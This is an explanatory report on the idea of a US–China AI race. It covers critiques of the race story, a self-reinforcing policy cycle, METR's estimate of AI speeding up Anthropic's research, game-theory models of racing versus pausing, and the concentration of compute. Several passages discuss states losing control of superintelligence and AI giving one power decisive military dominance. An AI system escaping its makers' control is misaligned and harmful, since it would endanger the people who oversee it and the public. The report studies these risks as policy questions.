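The best-known critic of the race story is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 about the effects of talking about AI as a race. In a later book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

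His main reason is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He finds the strong version of the story, in which the winner dominates the world, almost only in the West. He adds that many of its promoters stand to gain from it through investment, looser rules or influence. He calls the fiction dangerous because people use it to justify progress regardless of the consequences, and because China might start racing in earnest if it sees the United States doing so.

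This claim is narrower than it may sound, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-author Kristy Loke accept in The Wire China that the two countries will compete in AI. Transformer's article is not independent support for his view, because its author has written a paper with him and based much of the article on that paper. But the advertisements and policy submissions the article describes are public.

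Rendall and colleagues largely agree with him. They note that the AI contest lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats to get policies that suited them. But they think some people promoting the idea of a race probably believe in it.

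Some Chinese figures also talk about winning. After DeepSeek released R1, Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, said that China would eventually win the "AI war" with the United States, according to China Digital Times' *DeepSeek's Success Challenges Export-Control Strategy and Reignites US-China Rivalry* (2025). The security minister's article of September 2026 is more important because he sits in the government. Neither man is on record as saying that China is racing to superintelligence, so their words don't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim, but they do show that some people in China also treat AI as a contest between the two countries.

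### How officials and the public read DeepSeek

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) studied how people in the United States and China reacted to DeepSeek. They compared texts from the months after R1's release: US government documents, Chinese state media, and posts on the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They found three themes, which they call sovereignty, scale and openness, that tied physical things to political stories.

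The discussion of sovereignty was mostly about chips. DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export controls. A House committee saw this as evidence of loopholes in the controls, accused Nvidia of skirting the rules, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. The website of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, concluded instead that the controls had failed, and described them as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry.

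The public discussions were different again. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users linked the chips to the share price of Nvidia, which had just lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

DeepSeek appeared to have used far less compute than its American rivals, which might have weakened the case for enormous data centres. But neither the American nor the Chinese government gave up on building at scale, and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models were another reason to build faster.

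Liu and Widder conclude that all this commentary does not describe a real race, and that technology enthusiasts in both countries know this. Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that each government fitted the same event into a story it already believed. A Reddit user who worries about Nvidia's shares hasn't rejected the idea of a race, and two governments can interpret a model differently while competing over it. The study compares what people wrote, so it also can't show what officials would have done if nobody had talked about a race.

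### How a claim could make itself true

Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the results as proof of the race. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. With the rival's response included, the cycle has four steps:

1. American officials or companies claim that China is racing the United States and may win.
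2. Washington responds with more spending, lighter rules for its own companies or restrictions on China.
3. Beijing sees this, concludes that the United States wants to hold it back, and speeds up its own work.
4. Americans cite China's progress as proof that it was racing all along, and ask for more spending and restrictions.

The export controls are the best-documented case of the first two steps. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt warned about China's progress and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Biden administration introduced its chip controls the next year. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, much of the work on them traces back to a few people who had overlapped at the think tank CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked for the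 commission. Biden's officials later told Axios that every move was meant to keep China from beating America "to the AI punch". This is fairly good evidence that the idea of a race influenced policy, though much of the influence came from researchers and officials who feared a decisive strategic advantage, not only from companies that wanted contracts.

The third step is clearest in chips, where the controls made China's drive for self-sufficiency more urgent. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying China more chips will only speed up that drive. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions become more aggressive and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

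American rhetoric may also affect how people in China approach AI. Samm Sacks, a fellow at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote on his blog that he had to "join the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He also wrote that he didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports overwhelming support for him on Chinese technology forums. It attributes this support to Chinese technologists starting to see hostility to China as the only motive of American AI developers.

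Chinese official media are suspicious too. Global Times' *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* describes American security tests of Chinese models as part of a campaign to scare companies away from using those models. These examples show that Chinese engineers and journalists hear American talk about AI, but none shows that it changed a Chinese government decision.

Chinese policy may also have changed for other reasons. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Beijing has alternated between promoting and controlling AI since 2017, depending on how the leadership views China's economy and its technological position relative to other countries. If so, an economic slump or an American breakthrough would affect Chinese policy more than an American speech would.

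The fourth step came soon after R1's release. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Others cited DeepSeek's success with weakened chips as a reason for tighter controls. The cycle therefore describes the contest over chips well. There is much less evidence that the cycle has pushed the Chinese government into a race for superintelligence.

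### Do the promoters' interests matter?

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, and AI companies may notice a foreign competitor's progress before anyone else does. But their interests are a reason to check what they say, and some of their claims, such as Altman's about a Chinese Manhattan Project, have not held up. Schmidt's prediction for 2025 was also wrong because, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Chinese models have continued to trail American ones in general capability.

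Qian examines several other popular claims about China's advantages. A shortage of advanced chips limits Chinese AI more than a shortage of power does. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, despite worries that Chinese researchers are going home. Qian thinks such fears persist because people mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements, and because people who are anxious about losing look for evidence that they are losing.

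The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. A trade association that represents Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, has opposed strengthening them. Anthropic's willingness to ask for something its partners don't want is some evidence that it is sincere. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

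Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company thus describes the race in a way that suits its business. David Sacks defined winning similarly, as a world that runs on American technology. Officials who believe in a race can still want opposite policies, because they disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. If it is close and the first to build it will dominate, it makes sense to deny China chips. Several Trump advisers doubt that it is close, so they would rather have China depend on American chips than build its own.

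### Races that begin by mistake

The race could become real even if the critics are right about where the idea came from. The Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the effects of technology, compares AI with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1957 a US government study called the Gaither Report wrongly warned that the Soviet Union had massively expanded its nuclear arsenal. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap a central theme of his 1960 presidential campaign and sped up the American build-up after he won. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, though it also had other reasons, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

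On the Sinica Podcast, a panel discussed whether "rivalry" was the right word for relations between the two countries over technology. One answer was yes, because both sides believe it is. Samm Sacks replied that rivalry serves specific actors and interests. Both answers could be right. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the contest as real and describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

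Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument allows for this, since a claim can be false when people first make it and become true later. But his evidence can then go out of date. China's priorities in 2025 are a weak guide to how it will behave after several more years of export controls. How a race began still affects how it can be ended. If each government races only because it wrongly thinks the other is racing, better information might be enough to stop them, but once both have built up forces and industries in response, each has a real reason to fear the other.

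### What would show that talk drove policy?

The fact that a company talked about China and later got what it wanted doesn't show that the race argument persuaded officials. Better evidence would be internal records in which officials changed their minds because of the argument, or similar proposals that succeeded only when someone made it. The Senate vote on the moratorium suggests that the argument has limits, because senators from both parties who talk about beating China voted against a measure that companies had promoted on those grounds.

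It is hard to tell whether China is responding to American talk of a race or to American actions. The chip controls would have given China a reason to respond even if nobody had mentioned a race. The most useful evidence would be a decision that Chinese leaders made after American officials announced that the United States was racing but before it imposed any new restriction, and a record of the leaders' reasons.

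## When does it pay a state to race for advanced AI?

A government that enters a race because of exaggerated claims may still be right to race. That depends on how large and lasting the benefit of being first is, how much danger haste adds, and what the rival does.

### The case for a lasting prize

The boldest claims are about superintelligence, which here means AI far beyond human ability, though the Trump administration uses the word for all AI. Rendall and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* among the works arguing that whoever builds it first could take over the world. The usual mechanism is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that is good enough to do AI research helps build a better AI, which in turn helps build an even better one. If each round takes less time than the last, a country that starts a few months early could end up ahead by what would once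 have been many years of progress.

Situational Awareness (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, applies this idea to war. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if progress is very fast.

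But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could find the quietest submarines, send swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and run factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers could not easily disrupt them. A rival might also notice the construction of the factories needed to make the drones and interceptors. A disarming strike therefore seems to require a very fast industrial build-up as well as very fast research.

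Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more modest case, warning that calling the contest a race falsely implies a finish line. The prize it describes is a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. During that time, democracies would write the rules for AI and sell their systems to the world. Anthropic also expects armies to deploy some new AI abilities within weeks, and AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials.

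Anthropic gives the example of its own model, Mythos. If a Chinese company had built it first, China could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. That would have been a serious advantage, but perhaps a short one, since Z.ai said it had matched Mythos about four months after Anthropic described it. A four-month lead may be long enough to break into important networks, or to repair them, but it is far from lasting dominance.

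The argument about rules is harder to assess. In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese models stay slightly behind, but China gains influence over many countries by selling them cheap AI that is good enough. If that could happen, the power to set rules depends on having customers as well as having the best model.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best current evidence on the intelligence explosion comes from Anthropic, an American company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*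 (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that number too.

Part of the estimate rests on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people answered casually and one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress.

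There are also good reasons to be cautious about the main estimate. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement.

If the pace stayed doubled, Anthropic would make two years of progress every year, which is fast but steady. If the acceleration compounded instead, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Arbel and Tokson, writing six months before METR published its assessment, expected diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity as the eventual limits. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months,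 which counts against an early slowdown. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

How soon the follower gets the same boost also matters in a race between states. As an illustration, suppose one country is six months ahead and both make one unit of progress a year. The leader then doubles its pace, and the follower does the same six months later, by which time the gap has grown from half a unit to a whole unit. The follower is still six months behind, because it now covers a unit in six months, but the difference between the two countries' models has doubled. If the follower never speeds up, the gap grows by a unit every year.

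Anthropic seems to think others could copy what it has learned. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Why a lead may not last

AI companies have often lost their lead after showing what was possible. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Competitors can also copy each other. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and that Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods after R1 came out.

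A follower can copy some of a stronger model's abilities, even if the model's design is secret, by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. This is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could take more, because AI companies' data centres are easier to penetrate than a nuclear weapons laboratory. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could wipe out the American lead, but concludes that the companies should protect their secrets better and keep racing.

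Arbel and Tokson also ask what a government would have to do to make a temporary lead permanent. It could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and keep watching for any revival, or threaten annihilation until the rival submitted. A government unwilling to do any of these would keep its advantage only while its technology stayed ahead. A lasting prize is still possible, but the most ambitious version would require coercion on this scale.

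The economic gains are easier to share, because people in a country without a frontier developer can buy access to a foreign model. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the first company to develop advanced AI could keep even the market to itself, because AI products have few network effects. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful when a person's friends join it, as a social network does, so its users can more easily switch to a cheaper one.

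However, a government that depends on a rival's models could lose them if the rival stops selling during a crisis, when the government needs them most. This risk is a stronger reason to want good enough domestic models, or suppliers in several countries, than to insist on having the best model in the world.

### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen by spreading important technologies widely, more than by inventing them. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which improve for decades and are used in almost every industry. Their benefits come slowly because the way people work has to change too. A factory owner who replaces a steam engine with electric motors gains little until engineers rearrange the machines and workers learn new methods. In his theory, a state therefore benefits less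 from an early lead in inventing such a technology than from having many people who can put it to use.

Ding's historical cases fit this pattern. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine-based manufacturing across its economy. In the 1980s many Americans feared Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, yet the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead. Scharre's comparison of Britain and Germany with Russia supports the same conclusion.

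If AI follows the pattern, a government should care more about training, electricity and adoption than about reaching AGI a few months early. China's AI Plus plan looks sensible on this view. Anthropic calls model quality the most important front in the competition but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more effectively.

These transitions took decades, though. Unlike electricity, AI could do research that speeds up its own development, which might put one country far ahead before the other had time to adopt the new technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses work by Ding and Allan Dafoe to distinguish gradual progress from a sudden jump. If AI improves gradually, knowledge spreads and a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier. Only a sudden jump is likely to give the first state a decisive military advantage.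 It would also leave less time to learn how to control the new systems, so the race is more dangerous when a state has the most to gain from winning it.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest model of an AI race, two governments each decide whether to race or pause without knowing what the other will do.

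In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Promises alone don't help, because each has a reason to break them. In a trust dilemma, each government would rather pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Both a mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore stable, because neither side can gain by changing course alone.

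The same two governments can be in either situation, depending on how dangerous the race is. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Winning safely is worth 100, losing safely is worth −50, a mutual pause is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each side. A government that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has even odds of winning, so a race without a catastrophe is worth an average of (100 − 50) ÷ 2 = 25 to each.

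Take a catastrophe risk of 5% with one racer and 6% with two. The expected results for a government are:

- Racing alone: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45.
- Pausing while the rival races: 0.95 × (−50) − 0.05 × 1,000 = −47.5 − 50 = −97.5.
- Both racing: 0.94 × 25 − 0.06 × 1,000 = 23.5 − 60 = −36.5.

If the rival pauses, a government gets 45 from racing and 0 from pausing. If the rival races, the government gets −36.5 from racing and −97.5 from pausing. Racing is the better choice in both cases, so the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and each gets −36.5, although a mutual pause would have given each of them 0.

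Higher risks change the game:

| Risk with one racer / two racers | Race alone | Pause while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 6% | 95 − 50 = 45 | −47.5 − 50 = −97.5 | 23.5 − 60 = −36.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% / 12% | 90 − 100 = −10 | −45 − 100 = −145 | 22 − 120 = −98 | Match the rival |
| 10% / 20% | 90 − 100 = −10 | −45 − 100 = −145 | 20 − 200 = −180 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

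If the risk of disaster is 10% when one state races and 12% when both do, a state that races alone is sure to win but gets −10, which is worse than the 0 it gets from a mutual pause. But a government that expects its rival to race still prefers to join in, because racing gives it −98 and staying out gives it −145. If the risk when both race is 20% instead, joining gives it −180, so it does better to stay out and let the rival win. No treaty is then necessary, as long as both governments see the risk.

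The value of winning matters as much as the risk. With these numbers, racing against a rival that has paused stops being worthwhile once the risk passes about 9%. If followers catch up quickly, so that winning is worth only 20 and losing only −10, that threshold falls to about 2%. Even at the lowest risks in the table, racing alone would then give 19 − 50 = −31, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. How long a lead lasts can therefore affect whether a government should want to race at all, as well as how hard it should race.

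### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind such proposals: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally to survive. They argue that if both hold, racing is a mistake.

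If both governments believe that the first to build superintelligence could disarm the other, each has a reason to attack the other's project before it is finished. A government could avoid this danger if its rival didn't understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be little reason to race against it. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. The rival might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no spare time for safety. If the rival can steal the leader's work by spying, the leader loses its lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

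Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American government that won the race might destroy the democracy it meant to protect.

They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their example, a mutual pause is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and pausing while the other side races 0. With these preferences, pausing is a government's best choice if it sees a more than roughly 11% chance that its rival will pause too. They therefore think imperfect checks on an agreement could be enough.

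That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. In the illustrative game with risks of 10% and 12%, a government would have to be more than 82% sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself made sense. If it pauses and the rival races, it scores −145, which is 47 points worse than the −98 it would get by racing too. If it races against a rival that would have paused, it loses only 10 points. Both games are trust dilemmas in which both sides strongly prefer a mutual pause, but the illustrative game requires far more trust, and therefore much better ways of checking that the rival has paused.

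Aschenbrenner starts from much the same assumptions as Katzke and Futerman but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks any arms control agreement would be very unstable in the early period of superintelligence, because either side could quickly break out and win. In effect, he believes that a state does better by racing while its rival pauses than if both pause, which Katzke and Futerman deny. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely a leading country is to lose control of its own AI, or to provoke a war before finishing it.

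Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that fears catastrophe could still choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, racing halves the chance of the worst outcome. They would choose differently if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, or if they considered Chinese dominance much less bad than extinction.

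### When would a moratorium serve both states?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed model to try to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to make sense. In the model, two self-interested states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing brings none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be far greater than the value of winning.

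The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the two states, Δ, and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. If both choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, it gets a boost of B = 0.15/σ. This raises its chance to about 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to about 68% when σ is 0.2, because luck then plays a bigger part.

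Roussel and colleagues then find the values of C at which a state would change its mind. With p as its own chance of winning when both choose the same policy, a state should pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1.

It should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − p) − 1.

For equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a win is good, both should race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each should match the other. Above 8.9, both should pause whatever the other does. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because rushing is less likely to decide the winner. Reducing W to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9, because there is less to win.

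Unequal states can instead end up in what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", where a leader that is likely to win anyway pauses to stay safe and the follower races. If the leader would win 95% of the time under equal policies, racing against a pausing leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 5% to 19%. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the follower will race unless a catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as a win is good.

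These numbers make a moratorium look easy to justify, since extinction is surely more than a few times as bad as victory is good, but the model supports slow and careful development more directly than a ban. It assumes that one state always builds superintelligence in the end, even if both pause, so two equal states that pause each keep an even chance of a perfectly safe win. This makes pausing very attractive in the model, whereas a real moratorium might delay the benefits of superintelligence for decades and might not remove the danger. The same assumption affects the meaning of σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it measures only how easily luck can overcome a lead.

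The paper acknowledges several other simplifications in its model. Real governments make many decisions over time instead of one, and there may be more than two competitors. A state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence, perhaps an unsafe one. Leaders also face elections and other domestic pressures that can outweigh their country's long-term interests.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI has been rising, which would make a pause more attractive. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, the safety institutes that several governments have founded, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. The letter and polls show that many people are worried, but not how a head of government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

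### The inputs nobody can measure

No one knows the probability of a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. The games also depend on how much danger a second racer adds, which is even harder to estimate. In the illustrative game, raising the joint risk from 12% to 20% was enough to turn a trust dilemma into a clear case for pausing.

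Other inputs are partly value judgments, such as whether extinction is ten times or a hundred times as bad as victory is good. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000 in the illustrative game, racing alone is worthwhile only up to a risk of about 1%. If it counts as a loss of only 500, racing alone is worthwhile up to about 17%. A government that cares mainly about its own survival may assign a smaller loss to catastrophe than one that also counts foreigners and future generations.

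Governments act on their own estimates of the risks, so a government that thinks the risks are low can lead a more cautious one to race. Suppose one government puts the risks at 5% and 6%, while the other puts them at 10% and 12%. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but it races because it expects the first to race.

Because strength in AI is hard to measure, both governments may also be too confident of winning. In the game with risks of 10% and 20%, suppose that each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, which can't be true of both. Each now values a mutual race at 0.80 × 70 − 200 = −144, slightly better than the −145 it expects from pausing while its rival races. Pausing had been the best choice whatever the rival did, but now each government will race if it expects the other to.

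Misjudging a rival's intentions can do as much harm even when neither government wants to race. At risks of 10% and 12%, a government that races because it wrongly expects its rival to race ends up only 10 points worse off than if both had paused. The rival, which paused because it trusted that government, ends up 145 points worse off. A government that is unsure of its rival's intentions therefore has good reason to race.

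## How concentrated are AI firms and computing power, and in which countries?

Companies own most of the world's AI compute and build nearly all of the best models, although game theory treats the United States and China as the two players. Several of the largest companies compete with each other inside the United States, so counting companies can make AI look much less concentrated than counting countries does. Different countries also dominate different stages of the supply chain, and American companies can't make their best chips without suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

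### How to measure concentration

A concentration ratio is the combined share of the few largest firms in a market. In cloud computing, where companies rent out computing power over the internet, the three largest firms had 63% of the market in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain. The ratio doesn't show how the largest firms divide their share. Three firms with 21% each would have the same ratio as one firm with 61% and two with 1% each.

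The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) avoids this problem by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The three equal firms contribute 3 × 21² = 1,323 points, while the giant and its two small rivals contribute 61² + 1² + 1² = 3,723. The index runs from near 0, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same value, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

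American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, roughly the level of a market split equally among five or six firms. They adopted this threshold in 2023, down from 2,500 in their 2010 guidelines. A high HHI doesn't prove that the leading firms face weak competition, because a company can win a large share by being better than its rivals. The index also depends on how one defines the market.

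### Why firms and countries give different answers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If each held an equal 14.2%, together they would add 5 × 14.2² ≈ 1,008 points to a firm-level HHI. The other 29% would add very little if many small owners shared it. It would add at most 29² = 841 points, if a single owner held it all, bringing the total to 1,849, just above the threshold.

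Now suppose that the United States holds 75% of compute, China 15%, and five other countries 2% each. The country-level HHI is then

75² + 15² + 5 × 2² = 5,625 + 225 + 20 = 5,870.

That is more than three times the threshold, and equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The results differ so much because the country figure adds up the American firms' shares before squaring them. The five hyperscalers contribute about 1,008 points when counted as separate companies, but 71² = 5,041 when counted as one American bloc.

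These numbers are only illustrative because they combine different datasets. The 71% counts chips by owner at the end of 2025, the 75% and 15% come from an earlier count of chips by location, and the 2% shares are invented. The hyperscalers also don't own equal amounts. Epoch thinks Google has about a quarter of the world's compute and Meta about a tenth. If the other three split the rest of the 71% equally, the five would contribute about 1,160 points instead of 1,008.

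Firms can compete with each other even when one state dominates. A customer who dislikes Amazon's prices can rent computing power from Microsoft instead, but this choice is much less useful to a foreign government that fears the US will cut it off, since both companies must obey American law.

A firm can be hard to assign to a country because its headquarters and production may be in different places. Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the two in *AI supply chain country report*. Swiss companies occupy nine of the 137 positions they identify in the AI supply chain, but only one of those nine activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, but four of the activities take place in Vietnam. Neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its production is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

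### Who owns, hosts and uses the compute?

A chip can be owned by a company from one country, located in a second and used by a company from a third. Oracle, an American company, has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The chips there could be counted as American by owner, Indonesian by location or Chinese by user.

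Researchers usually add up different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares each chip's peak number of simple calculations per second with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

American companies dominate ownership of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in its figures. It also places a significant minority of the world's compute in an "Other" category, whose owners Epoch AI can't identify individually.

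In May 2025, GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips) located in the United States had about three-quarters of the world's total GPU cluster performance, and those in China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares, although they had long been strong in scientific supercomputing.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published new estimates based on customs records and China's domestic chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The method works because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most pass through Taiwanese customs (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report). This gives much wider coverage than a list of known data centres.

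The American share of new compute is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that summarises the same data, puts it at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the compute, so the average AI chip that went there was about half as powerful as the average chip that went elsewhere.

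Individual data centres show a similar gap. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch estimates that the site has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expects Horinger to reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. One site can't establish the size of a national gap, but only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres that Epoch was tracking in July 2026 were in China (Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

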